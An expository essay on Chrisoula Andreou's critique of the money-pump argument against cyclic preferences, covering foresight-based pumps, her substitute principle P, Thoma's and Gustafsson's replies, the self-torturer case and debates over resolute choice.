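# Andreou's "Cashing Out the Money-Pump Argument": what money pumps show about cyclic preferences

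## Cyclic preferences and how a money pump works

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have used the idea to argue that a rational person's preferences cannot form a cycle. In "Cashing Out the Money-Pump Argument" (2016), the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that the premise usually given for this argument assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, and she proposes a less controversial starting point.

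### Preferences that run in a circle

To strictly prefer one option to another is to favor it, with no tie between them. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Preferences are cyclic if a chain of strict preferences leads back to the option where it began. Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, and the person who has them cannot list the options from best to worst. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle, as when someone prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z. The classic money pump applies only to cyclic preferences.

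A sensible person can come to have cyclic preferences, even though they sound like a symptom of confusion. In *Advice for the Steady* (2017), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a renter choosing among three apartments with the same affordable rent. The renter cares about size, view and commute.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
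| C | 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A because the extra room and the lovely view outweigh the long commute. She prefers C to B because she will put up with the wall for even more room and half the commute. But she also prefers A to C because A's five-minute commute and garden make up for its lack of space. She can give a decent reason for each preference, and together they form a cycle.

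The loop arises because, in each pair, the apartment she prefers wins on two of the three counts. The same thing happens in elections, where a majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter ranks the candidates in a consistent order. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz wrote that pairwise comparisons in several respects at once readily produce cycles. He gives an extreme case with a hundred options and a hundred respects. Each option after the first is better than the one before it in ninety-nine respects, and the first is better than the hundredth in ninety-nine respects.

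Cycles can also arise from differences too small to notice. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends such arguments, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Real people seem to have preferences like these. Andreou's entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to work in economics and psychology suggesting that intransitive preferences may be quite common.

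### The standard pump

Suppose the renter has apartment A, and a rental agency learns her preferences. The agency offers her B instead, and she accepts because she prefers B to A. Next it offers her C, and she accepts because she prefers C to B. Finally it offers her A−, which is apartment A with a $25 fee. She prefers A to C by enough to cover the fee, so she takes A−. She now has the apartment she started with and is $25 poorer, and the agency can repeat the same series of offers. She could have kept A for nothing by turning down the first offer.

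The last trade assumes that the renter prefers A− to C. Her preference for A over C doesn't guarantee this, since $25 might be too much. Thoma replies that some smaller sum will then work. Gustafsson turns this into a general principle: if someone strictly prefers one thing to another, she also prefers some slightly worse version of it to the other. Without this principle, a person with cyclic preferences could escape every pump by never paying for anything. But the smallest payment is one cent, and even that might conceivably be enough to cancel her preference. Gustafsson therefore replaces the sure payment with a small chance of having to pay, so the exploiter makes money only some of the time but still risks nothing.

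The argument does not depend on money either. As Thoma says, getting A back could instead require a trip to the agency to sign a new lease, or involve the embarrassment of changing one's mind yet again. As long as A− is worse than A in one respect the renter cares about and the same in every other, she prefers A to A−. It is natural to assume that she also prefers B to A−, since she already prefers B to A without the fee. She then ranks A− below A and B but above C. Thoma (2024) observes in *Preferences* that these additions simply turn the loop of three options into a loop of four.

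This literature began with an example in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). A department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige is worth more to him than $500. But he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full one, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the title. The department head lets him move up from assistant to associate for $25, then from associate to full professor for another $25. The department head then offers to move him back to assistant professor, which he prefers to being a full professor.

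The three philosophers credited the story to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation; the name "money pump" came ten years later. It is unclear what they wanted the story to prove. Just before telling it, they argue that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever he picks, he prefers another. That argument doesn't depend on trades or fees. Gustafsson, who has defended a single-choice argument of this kind, doubts that the three meant the trades to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept, though later writers took the trades to be the point.

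### The foresight objection

The renter lost her $25 because she considered each offer as if it were the last. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person "need not act as if he wore blinders" and can stop accepting offers once he sees where they are leading.

The pump would still work if the renter didn't know what offers were coming, but her loss would then not show that her preferences are irrational. As Rabinowicz points out, anyone can lose money to an opponent who knows more without being irrational. The loss counts against her preferences only if she suffers it while knowing everything the agency knows, including the full list of offers.

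So give her the list and let her reason backward from its end, a method that decision theorists call backward induction. She first asks what she would do at the last step, treats the answer as a fact about her future, and then works toward the present:

- At the third step she would have C and could trade it for A−. She prefers A− to C, so she would trade.
- At the second step she would have B. Accepting C would therefore really mean ending up with A−. She prefers B to A−, so she would keep B.
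- At the first step she has A. Accepting B means ending up with B, which she prefers to A, so she accepts.

She makes one trade, stops, and lives in B without having paid anything, even though her preferences are still cyclic. She would also be safe if she ranked A− above B, because she would foresee that the first trade leads to A− and would keep A.

Edward McClennen in 1990 and Rabinowicz in 1995 both argued along these lines that someone who reasons backward escapes the pump. The objection was so widely accepted that Rabinowicz later described the older view, that cyclic preferences can be exploited, as quite unpopular, although by then he had changed his mind about the objection.

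### Pumps that foresight does not stop

The renter's escape depends on the offers ending once she says no. In the fall of 1997, Rabinowicz noticed what happens if the agency is persistent instead. A persistent agency makes exactly three offers, and if she refuses one, it makes the same offer again at the next step. The trades are still from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A−.

At the third and last step she will accept whatever is offered, since she always prefers it to what she has. If she has B at the second step, refusing C means that she will accept it at the third, while accepting C leads to A−. She prefers A− to C, so she accepts. If she still has A at the second step, accepting B leads to C and refusing it leads to B. She prefers C to B, so she accepts. At the first step, then, accepting B leads to A− and refusing it leads to C. Since she prefers A− to C, she accepts all three offers,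 knowing that she will end up paying $25 for the apartment she already had.

The weak point of this pump is its use of backward induction. To decide at the first step, the renter must predict what she would do after every possible move, including moves that a rational person would not make. She has little reason to trust that she would choose rationally in a situation she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson shows that this doubt is enough for her to escape the pump. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would then mistakenly stay in B, whereas if she refused it, she would trade sensibly and end up in C. She prefers C to B, so she refuses. Her expectations are consistent, because refusing is then the rational move and she expects to make the mistake only after an irrational one.

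Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a way to do without the doubtful predictions. In their version the offer to pay comes first. With the options relabeled to fit the apartments, it goes like this. The renter has A and knows that she faces up to three choices:

1. Take A−, which means paying $25 to keep A with no further offers, or go on.
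2. Take C, which ends the offers, or go on.
3. Take B, or keep A for free.

At the third choice she would take B, because she prefers it to A. Turning down the second offer would therefore get her B, but she prefers C, so she would take C. Turning down the first offer would then get her C, but she prefers A− to C, so she pays the $25 immediately. Yet she could have kept A for free by turning down all three offers.

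Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the renter never has to consider how she would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can therefore prove their result from a much weaker assumption, namely that she stays rational, and keeps trusting her own rationality, as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose that going on at the first choice is rational. Then she is still rational at the second choice. If going on were rational there too, she would still be rational at the third choice and would take B. But she prefers C to B, so going on at the second choice is irrational, and she takes C instead. Since she prefers A− to C, going on at the first choice is also irrational, contrary to what we supposed.

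The loss need not stay small. Suppose the renter's preferences around the loop hold at any price, provided the apartment she prefers costs only a cent more than the other. The agency can then draw up a very long list of offers that ends with a choice between keeping A for free and taking B for one cent. The offer before that is C for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the first offer, to keep A for $1,000,000.02, which she accepts by the same reasoning.

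In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Tom Dougherty tried to avoid backward induction altogether. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A vendor offers her three swaps: strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, chocolate for her strawberry, and vanilla for her chocolate. Accepting each swap is better for her whatever she decides about the other two, because she gets a pint she prefers to the one she gives up. She therefore doesn't need to predict her own choices. She accepts all three swaps and ends up with a pint of each flavor, as before, but less money.

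This simpler version applies to fewer cases. Jones's preference for one flavor over another must not depend on what else is in her freezer, so the argument leaves out a renter who wants a single home. Her decisions must also not causally influence one another. If refusing the first swap would cause her to refuse the rest, and accepting it would cause her to accept the rest, she should refuse. Dougherty thinks it is enough that her choices don't change her preferences and that she decides based only on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a choice made now may still affect how rationally she chooses later. The pump with the payment up front avoids both difficulties and is the strongest of these versions against the apartment hunter.

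### From the loss to a charge of irrationality

Even that pump leaves something to explain, because the renter's decision to pay looks quite reasonable. She knows that if she goes on she will take C, and $25 is a fair price for avoiding it. In what sense, then, could she have had A for free? At the first choice she had no way of making her later self turn down C and B. Gustafsson accepts that the payment is rational given her preferences and directs the charge at the preferences themselves: the cycle is the reason she cannot count on herself to keep A. (Whether she could do so by settling on a plan and sticking to it is a separate dispute.)

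From that reply we know what is to blame for the loss, but not whether the loss shows that the preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz, who did more than anyone to prove that foresight is no protection, doubts that it does. He compares the renter with someone who has good reason to expect that she will soon be brainwashed into being unduly skeptical about some claim. She would be sensible not to let her present beliefs follow the ones she expects to have. But this exposes her to a series of bets, each attractive when a bookmaker offers it, that together guarantee her a loss. If well-founded beliefs can be exploited, perhaps well-founded preferences can be too, and the renter had reasons for every one of hers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint paper.

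The loss alone does not establish irrationality, so the argument also needs a premise about what is wrong with ending up at A−. Writers usually add that it is irrational to choose one's way to an option when one prefers another that was available (a "dispreferred alternative"). The renter has done that, since she prefers A to A− and could have had A. Andreou asks whether the money-pump argument can safely rest on this premise.

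## Andreou's criticism and her substitute premise

Andreou argues that if we base the money-pump argument on the premise that choosing a dispreferred alternative is irrational, we assume the conclusion and make the trades unnecessary. She keeps the argument but replaces this premise with one that a defender of cyclic preferences could accept.

### Who relies on the premise

Andreou points to two philosophers, Isaac Levi and Johan Gustafsson. Isaac Levi, in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), described money pumps as meant to show that people who violate a requirement such as acyclicity "end up choosing options that are dominated by other options available to them". (One option dominates another if it is better whatever happens.)

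Levi thought that money pumps fail to show this, and Rabinowicz explains why in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. When the persistent agency makes its first offer, the renter can only accept or refuse that offer. She can predict what she will do later but cannot decide it yet, so refusing all three offers is not one of her options. Levi therefore compares her loss to a tax on her preferences, and paying a tax is not irrational. Rabinowicz replies with a different case, in which the renter could settle the whole series at the start but takes the offers one at a time anyway, so refusing all three was one of her options.

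Levi and Rabinowicz argue about whether the renter could have kept A. Andreou asks what would be wrong with the renter ending up with something else if she could have kept A.

### One choice among three apartments

In 2013 Gustafsson argued that if the fault lies in choosing against one's preferences, a single choice is enough to expose it. Suppose the agency offers all three leases at once and the renter has to sign one. She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, so whichever lease she signs, she prefers another. Foresight can't help her, because there are no later offers to foresee. Gustafsson concluded that the usual objections to the money pump are irrelevant.

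Yair Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, replied that a person's preferences between each pair of three options need not determine what she prefers when all three are available. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying home, and staying home to visiting Rome. He thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering, and cultured to choose Rome over the mountains. If he can do any of the three, he can happily go to Rome.

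One could deny that Maurice has cyclic preferences by treating staying home as a different option when mountaineering is the alternative, since it means something different to him then. If we could always distinguish options this way, nobody could have cyclic preferences, and a requirement to avoid them would rule nothing out. Yair Levy therefore considers someone who must treat the two versions of an option as equivalent. He argues that even her preferences between pairs of options don't settle which she prefers among three.

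This reply works better for Maurice's case than for the renter's. The view from B and the commute from A stay the same when the agency adds a third lease, so she has no obvious reason to stop preferring B to A. Still, Gustafsson needs to assume that the renter's preferences carry over from two options to three. And Levy claims only that the single choice fails to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

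Adrian Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objected that a single choice can't reveal a cycle. Her argument assumes the theory of revealed preference, on which a person's choices determine what she prefers. On this theory, if the renter makes one choice and signs for A, she most prefers A. She could show a cycle only by choosing several times. Piper has criticized the theory elsewhere, but she thinks that Davidson and his colleagues held it and that Gustafsson needs to offer an alternative. The apartment example suggests one, since the renter can compare the apartments in pairs and have reasons for all three preferences before she signs anything.

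Andreou's criticism doesn't depend on either reply. She can agree that the renter will end up with a dispreferred alternative whichever lease she signs, and still deny that this counts against the renter's preferences.

### Begging the question

Andreou's argument can be reconstructed in these steps:

1. Suppose the money-pump argument rests on the premise that it is irrational to choose one's way to a dispreferred alternative.
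2. If someone's preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, then whichever she chooses when all three are available is a dispreferred alternative.
3. So, given the premise, every choice she could make among the three is irrational.
4. A person whose preferences are rational always has at least one option that it is rational to choose.
5. So the premise already implies that her preferences are irrational, before anyone has offered her a trade.
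6. Anyone who thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational will therefore reject the premise, and using it against them begs the question.
7. The trades and the fee contribute nothing to this reasoning, so they are a distraction.
8. A charitable reading of the money-pump argument should therefore look for another premise.

Step 6 needs some defense, because the premises of any valid argument imply its conclusion, and not every valid argument begs the question. Whether an argument begs the question depends on whether someone who doubts the conclusion has an independent reason to accept the premise.

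Thoma agrees that the argument is circular and explains why. Decision theorists usually assume that one should maximize, which means choosing an option only if no available option is preferred to it. This seems obvious for someone who can rank her options from best to worst, because by taking the best she frustrates none of her preferences. But the renter frustrates a preference whatever she chooses. The usual case for maximization assumes orderly preferences, so we can't use maximization to show that preferences must be orderly.

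Someone with cyclic preferences can still choose well or badly, so she needn't accept that every choice is equally irrational. A defender of the premise might object that choosing one thing while preferring another is simply what irrational choice is, and Davidson and his colleagues defined rational choice in nearly those terms. But preferences can guide choice in other ways. Thoma cites a rule from Thomas Schwartz: find the smallest group of options such that one prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it, then choose any member. Under this rule, the renter may choose A, B or C, but not a fourth apartment that is tiny and windowless with a two-hour commute, because she prefers all the others to it.

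Step 7 is easiest to see without the fee. Suppose the renter trades A for B and B for C at no charge, and then stops. Her own choices have led her to a dispreferred alternative, since she could have kept A, which she prefers to C. If that were the fault, the example could end there. Nobody ends it there, because the striking part is that she pays $25 for the apartment she already had.

Gustafsson noticed that his premise made the trades unnecessary, so he dropped them in favor of the single choice. Andreou takes the same fact as a reason to doubt that the premise captures what is wrong with being pumped.

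### Choices with no rational option

Andreou notes that step 4 is an assumption. It would be false if a rational person could face a rational dilemma, a situation in which every available choice is irrational. In that case, proving that the renter must choose irrationally would not show that her preferences are irrational. Similarly, someone who has promised to help two friends might learn, through no fault of his own, that he can help only one. He will break a promise whatever he does, but it doesn't follow that he was wrong to make either promise.

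In his 2022 book, Gustafsson deals with this by explicitly adopting the principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation. His reason is that there is no "rational luck", meaning that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which choices she happens to face. The principle is plausible, but no money pump can establish it. Someone who believes in rational dilemmas can accept every result about who gets pumped and still keep her cyclic preferences.

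### Principle P

Andreou's substitute premise, principle P, is that it is irrational for an agent to choose their way to an option if another available option differs from it in only one respect the agent cares about, and the agent prefers the other option in that respect. P applies to both single choices and series of choices.

The renter violates P if she ends up with A−, which differs from A only in the $25 fee. P allows her to choose either A or B when she could have had the other, because those apartments differ in size, view and commute. The same is true of the other pairs in the original loop, so P forbids the loss without forbidding every choice in the cycle.

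P is less controversial because the renter can accept it without giving up any of her defense of her cyclic preferences. She defended them by saying that each apartment has real advantages over another. She can't defend choosing A− over A in this way, because A− has no advantages over A.

P is less neutral about cycles that come from differences too small to notice. Thoma discusses the self-torturer, a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device with 1,000 settings, from no pain to excruciating pain, and he receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings. If they really don't differ in pain, the only difference is that the higher setting comes with more money. P would then rule out stopping anywhere but at the top, which is the setting he has most reason to avoid. One could reply that neighboring settings must differ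 slightly in pain, so they differ in two respects and P doesn't apply. Even so, P works best for cycles like the renter's, where the differences are easy to notice.

An infinite series of offers is a problem for P even when nobody has cyclic preferences. Gustafsson imagines someone who simply prefers more money to less, and who can keep trading for more and stop whenever she likes. Wherever she stops, she could have had the same thing with more money, so P forbids every stopping point. P also forbids her to go on forever, because she would then have to give all the money back and pay a little extra.

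If we keep P as it stands, a person with perfectly good preferences can face a rational dilemma, and the assumption in step 4 is false. Alternatively, we could restrict P to cases with finitely many options, or restrict it as Gustafsson does in his 2022 book. His main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept by walking away from every offer. The infinite trader who stops while she is ahead has not done that. Gustafsson's premise is close to Andreou's, since both concern an option that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same.

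### Why stopping at B looked like an escape

P also makes sense of the debate about foresight. In the standard pump, a renter who reasons backward trades A for B and then stops. Schick, McClennen and Rabinowicz all took this to be a way out. But it wouldn't be one if the fault were choosing a dispreferred alternative, because she prefers C to B and could have had C.

Thoma points out that we don't ordinarily think anything has gone wrong when the agent stops at B. (We might if the move itself had taken time or trouble that she could have avoided.) P supports this reaction. B differs from each of the other options in several respects, so she can stop there without violating P.

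P also makes better sense of the other side of the debate. Rabinowicz invented a persistent agency, and he and Gustafsson later moved the payment to the start. They needed these changes only because a person who stops at B has not paid for what she could have kept. This history is good evidence that P comes closer than the old premise to what people found disturbing about the pump, though it doesn't prove that P is true.

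### What makes the loss worse than the other choices

Thoma asks what could justify P. She attributes to most decision theorists the view that a choice is rational if it serves the person's preferences between whole outcomes. On this view, the renter's preference for A over A− is the same kind of preference as her preference for B over A. Whatever she chooses, she frustrates some preference, and the view gives no reason why frustrating the first of these two preferences should be worse than frustrating the second.

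Thoma argues that the difference lies in the renter's desires about the features of the apartments. If the renter takes A when she could have had B, she gives up space and a view but gets a shorter commute. If she takes A− when she could have had A, she gives up $25 and gets nothing she wants in return. P is plausible because anyone who violates it frustrates a desire for no reason. So when P refers to the respects a person cares about, it relies on something other than preferences between whole outcomes.

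Thoma has independent reasons to treat these desires as more basic than preferences. The renter prefers C to B because she wants more space and a shorter commute, not the other way around. A person's preferences can also misrepresent her desires. Thoma imagines preferring the salad at a cafeteria because it is usually the healthy choice, and still preferring it on a day when it is *Wurstsalat*, which is made of sausage. That looks like a mistake, but it is hard to explain why if preferences between whole meals are the final standard.

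She goes too far, however, when she claims that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes could permit C and forbid A−. She argues that the two options are in the same position, since the renter prefers each to one other option and prefers two other options to it. But a rule that Gustafsson discusses distinguishes them. It forbids any "covered" option, where X is covered if some available option Y is preferred both to X and to everything X is preferred to. A covers A−, because the renter prefers A both to A− and to C, the only option she ranks below A−. Nothing covers C, because the renter prefers C to B, and the only options she prefers to C are A and A−, neither of which she prefers to B.

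| Rule | What the renter may choose from A, B, C and A− |
|---|---|
| Maximization | nothing |
| Schwartz's rule | A, B, C or A− |
| Principle P | A, B or C |
| No covered options | A, B or C |

So someone who cares only about preferences between whole outcomes can reach the same verdict as P in this case, but she would have a harder time explaining it. Suppose we replaced A− with a different apartment that the renter ranked in the same place. The rule against covered options would still forbid choosing the new apartment, even if it had advantages over A. P would no longer apply, because the renter would not be giving up something for nothing. Thoma's account explains why paying the fee is a special kind of mistake.

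### From the loss to the preferences

P implies that the renter should not end up with A−, but P alone does not show that her preferences are irrational. If the agency offers her the three leases at once, with an optional $25 fee for A, she can sign any of them and decline to pay. Thoma observes that this defeats the single-choice argument, because the renter can follow both Schwartz's rule and P without changing her preferences. With P as the premise, the argument needs the series of trades, which is therefore no longer a distraction.

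Even when the offers come in a series, she can avoid the loss by turning them all down. When the offer to pay comes first, she pays only because she expects to follow her preference at each later step. To turn P into an argument against her preferences, we must add both that a rational person follows her preference at every step and that rational preferences never force anyone into irrationality. With these assumptions, we can blame the loss on her cyclic preferences.

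Gustafsson defends a principle that supports the first addition. He says that whether it is rational to choose an option depends only on what the person can still reach. At the last step of the standard pump, the renter can choose only between C and A−. On his principle, it no longer matters that she once had A for free, so she should pay. Under P, the whole series matters, including the fact that A was once available. A defender of cyclic preferences can accept P and reject Gustafsson's principle. She would then say that the renter's mistake was to judge each trade on its own.

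We also have some reason to doubt P when it applies to a series of choices, because a person's desires can change along the way. Avoiding the loss may then require a step that her desires at the time don't support. Thoma therefore proposes a weaker principle, that a series of choices ending in such a loss is irrational if the person could have avoided the loss through another series in which her desires at the time supported each step.

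Even the weaker principle may be too strong. Thoma takes an example from Broome, in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham can't rank obedience against his son's life, so either choice seems permissible. He sets out to make the sacrifice, reconsiders halfway up the mountain and turns back. Isaac is alive but no longer trusts him, as he still would if Abraham had stayed home. Abraham has violated the weaker principle as well as P, though each decision seemed reasonable when he made it. Thoma replies that some actions may be irrational only as part of a series. She adds that we would judge Abraham more harshly if he kept going up and down the mountain.

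If we accept the weaker principle, it is harder to blame the renter's preferences. Suppose her desires for space, a view and a short commute don't settle which apartment she should take, so they would also support keeping A. Then paying was irrational, because she could have avoided the loss by turning down the offers. But she could have done that without giving up her cyclic preferences. Suppose instead that her desires required her to follow her preference at every step. Then no acceptable series of choices would have saved her the $25, so she was not irrational under that principle.

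Thoma believes that Andreou intended P to support a successful argument against cyclic preferences. For P to do so, there must be something wrong with a renter who keeps her cyclic preferences and refuses to pay. In *Disorderly Preferences* (2023), Andreou also discusses how one might defend cyclic preferences.

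## Can an agent keep cyclic preferences and avoid the loss?

Andreou thinks so. In her book *Choosing Well* (2023), she argues that cyclic preferences can be rational as long as the person who has them sometimes acts against them. She agrees that rational people don't knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free. But she rejects the assumption that they follow their preferences at every step.

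It is harder to say when to hold back. Usually we show restraint by turning down something tempting for something we prefer overall. The renter can't do that, because she prefers another apartment to whichever one she settles on. Andreou therefore argues in the book's chapter *Instrumental Rationality Revamped* (2023) that rational choice must depend on something besides preferences.

### Why principle P is not enough

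Principle P is enough to guide the renter, who may end up in any of the three apartments but shouldn't pay the fee. It doesn't help Quinn's self-torturer, who gets $10,000 each time he turns up his device by one imperceptible step. In the version Andreou uses, the settings run from 0 to 1,000, and once a week the man can compare them all before he decides whether to move up. He can never go back down permanently. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but if he always follows that preference, he ends up with $10 million and excruciating pain, and he would rather be back at 0 with nothing.

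This doesn't violate P. Setting 1,000 leaves him with more pain than setting 0 but also more money, and he cares about both. The same is true when setting 1,000 is compared with any other setting at which he would be noticeably more comfortable. So he has made a terrible series of choices, but he hasn't given up something for nothing.

Andreou explains the man's mistake by distinguishing preferences, which rank one option against another, from categorial appraisals, which judge an option to be "great", "good" or "terrible" in itself. The man's appraisals need not form a loop, even though his preferences do. He might find the lowest settings satisfactory, the middle ones great and the highest ones terrible. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, proposes a rule for cases like his, where the person prefers some other option to whichever one they choose.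 Under this rule, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. If every option is bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable. But if setting 0 is satisfactory and setting 20 is great, he shouldn't stop at 0.

The rule has to apply to the whole series. The boundaries between the categories are vague, so no single step takes him from a clearly great setting to a clearly worse one. If he applied his categories only to the next step, they would never give him a reason to stop.

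The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum accepts in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) that an agent can go badly wrong without taking a wrong step. He imagines someone who wants to write a book but often has something else she would rather do. No single lost afternoon prevents her from writing it, yet she never does. Tenenbaum concludes that she was irrational over the whole period but not at any moment in it. Andreou is less sure. Someone who has just turned on the oven to bake a cake is already making it, even if a kitchen fire stops her a minute later. In the same way, the would-be author may already be frittering away her life on a particular afternoon, and that may make her irrational that afternoon.

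### Whether the self-torturer has a best setting

*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) sets out a reply on behalf of standard choice theory, which is that a rational self-torturer wouldn't have cyclic preferences. As he gets richer, each further $10,000 is worth less to him, while each step still adds pain. The extra money outweighs the extra pain at first but not later, so he is best off at some intermediate setting and, if rational, would not prefer the next one.

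For example, suppose that his nth payment is worth 1,000/n units of well-being to him, so the first is worth 1,000 and the second 500, and that each step of pain lowers his well-being by 9 units. The 111th payment is worth slightly more than 9 units and the 112th slightly less, so he should stop at 111. All thousand payments together are worth about 7,485 units, but all the pain lowers his well-being by 9,000, so he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000. Economists reason the same way about how much pollution a society should allow.

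On this account, the "great" settings are those near the peak. Andreou's rule would still be good advice, but a single consistent ranking would explain why.

Budolfson also describes a case that makes this reply harder to accept. Suppose a technician starts the man at his best setting and offers him a single step up, with no further offers. The man knows the step would leave him slightly worse off overall. But he wouldn't notice the extra pain and would notice the $10,000, so it may seem reasonable to prefer the higher setting. If that preference is reasonable even when he starts at his best setting, it is hard to see why it would be unreasonable at any other, and his preferences would then be cyclic again.

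One could defend the man's preference on the principle that it is rational to prefer Y to Z if Y is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any other. Many people will reject this principle because it gives no weight to small harms that add up to a disaster. Andreou can accept it more easily because she has a separate rule that requires the man to stop before the disaster.

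Budolfson's other objection is practical. The man can try out every level of pain at the start, but he can't know what it would be like to live with each one, or how it would compare with a fortune he has never had. So he can't tell in advance which settings are great. Budolfson advises him to keep going until he can tell he has passed the best setting, and then stop. Budolfson adds that Andreou's rule allows the man to stop at the low end of the great settings, before he has enough evidence that he has reached them.

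This is a fair complaint about the rule's usefulness, but it doesn't show that the rule has the wrong aim, since a person can rightly want a great outcome without a reliable way to find one. As Budolfson acknowledges, standard choice theory is no more helpful here. His own advice also has a drawback, because the man can't go back once he learns that he has gone too far.

### A rule that uses only preferences

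Andreou claims that without categorial appraisals, every option in a loop like the self-torturer's would be as permissible as any other. Thoma argued in 2024 that this is false if we are willing to judge whole series of choices. Schwartz's rule does permit everything in the loop, but the rule against covered options doesn't. The renter's preferences show why:

| Apartment | She prefers it to | She prefers to it |
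|---|---|---|
| A | C, A− | B |
| B | A, A− | C |
| C | B | A, A− |
| A− | C | A, B |

A covers A−, since it beats both A− and C, the only apartment that A− beats. Nothing covers the other three:

- B beats A, but A beats C and B doesn't.
- C beats B, but B beats A and C doesn't.
- A and A− both beat C, but C beats B and neither of them does.

If the renter applies the rule to everything that the series of offers could lead to, it forbids only the loss.

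The rule also gives a sensible result for the self-torturer. Suppose that at setting 100 he has $1 million and only mild pain. He prefers this to setting 1,000 and to the agonizing settings just below it, which are the only ones that 1,000 beats. So 100 covers 1,000, and he shouldn't end up at 1,000. The rule never forbids every option, because at least one is always uncovered.

To show that we need categories as well, we would have to find an uncovered option in a lower category than another available option. Thoma thinks this could happen only if the person's preferences and categories were badly matched, as when someone prefers an option she considers okay to one she considers great. We would then suspect that she was mistaken about her preferences or her categories.

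Thoma doesn't think that preferences settle what a person should choose, either. If the renter came to prefer A− to A, she still shouldn't pay $25 for nothing. But the same would be true if she judged A− to be great and A to be merely good. For Thoma, preferences and categories both summarize what a person thinks about particular features, such as the view or the pain, and either summary can be wrong. If preferences can handle the money pump and the self-torturer, these cases give us no reason to add categories.

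This is a good objection to Andreou's use of categories, but it supports the more controversial part of her theory. Thoma's solution works only if the renter judges the series as a whole and is willing to act against a preference along the way.

### When A is no longer available

Gustafsson shows that the renter can still lose money if she applies the covering rule afresh at each step. At the start she considers all four outcomes, sees that C is permissible, and trades from A to B and then from B to C. At the third offer she can choose only between C and A−. Only A covered A−, and A is no longer available. Since she prefers A− to C, the rule now requires her to pay for A−.

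The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that she could protect herself earlier. Under his policy of self-regulation, she avoids where possible any step from which permissible choices might lead to an outcome she wouldn't have chosen from the full list. When the offer to pay comes first, she turns it down, because she wouldn't choose A− from the full list.

Gustafsson replies that his argument for paying in that case still applies to her, since its only assumptions are that she stays rational and trusts herself to do so. He also constructs a pump that self-regulation doesn't stop. Adapted to the apartments, it begins with a free lottery ticket that gives the renter an equal chance of A, B or C. The agency offers to replace it with a ticket that has the same chances but adds a $25 fee. If she refuses, the agency will wait for the draw and then offer her, for $50, the apartment she prefers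 to the one she has drawn. Suppose she would accept that second offer whichever apartment she drew. Refusing the first offer then also gives her an equal chance of each apartment, but with a $50 fee. She would rather keep the free ticket than end up with either fee, so self-regulation doesn't favor one option over the other, and she pays the $25.

To keep what the free ticket gives her, she would have to turn down the $50 offer even though she prefers to accept it. She needs resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even when she would then prefer to depart from it.

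### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson examines six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all. On one account, adopting a plan changes the renter's preferences so that she prefers A to everything else. This saves her money, but only because she has given up her cyclic preferences, which the money-pump argument was meant to show she should do. On another, adopting a plan makes her unable to accept later offers, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that the original case gave her no such option. If we add it, we can also make it so expensive that she would rather not use it, and then the pump works again.

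On a third account, she cares about sticking to her plan, or about not being pumped. At the last offer she could then prefer C to A− because taking A− would complete the pump. Some writers describe this as a second-order preference, a preference about which of her preferences to act on. Gustafsson answers that if this preference affects what she prefers overall, it belongs among her ordinary preferences. He also thinks it would be irrational, because the chance to have A for free is a sunk cost, gone whatever she does now. He says there is nothing wrong with paying for something that one can no longer have for free.

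On a more modest account, an agent should keep to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help the renter, who does prefer to depart from hers.

Andreou's view is closest to the remaining account, on which the renter keeps to the plan even though she prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that her preferences already take into account everything she cares about, so if she still prefers to depart from the plan, keeping to it is irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that keeping to a plan can be worthwhile because it leaves a person better off than if she had never made the plan. Gustafsson replies that when the moment comes, she has already made the plan and can only choose between keeping to it and departing from it, and she prefers to depart.

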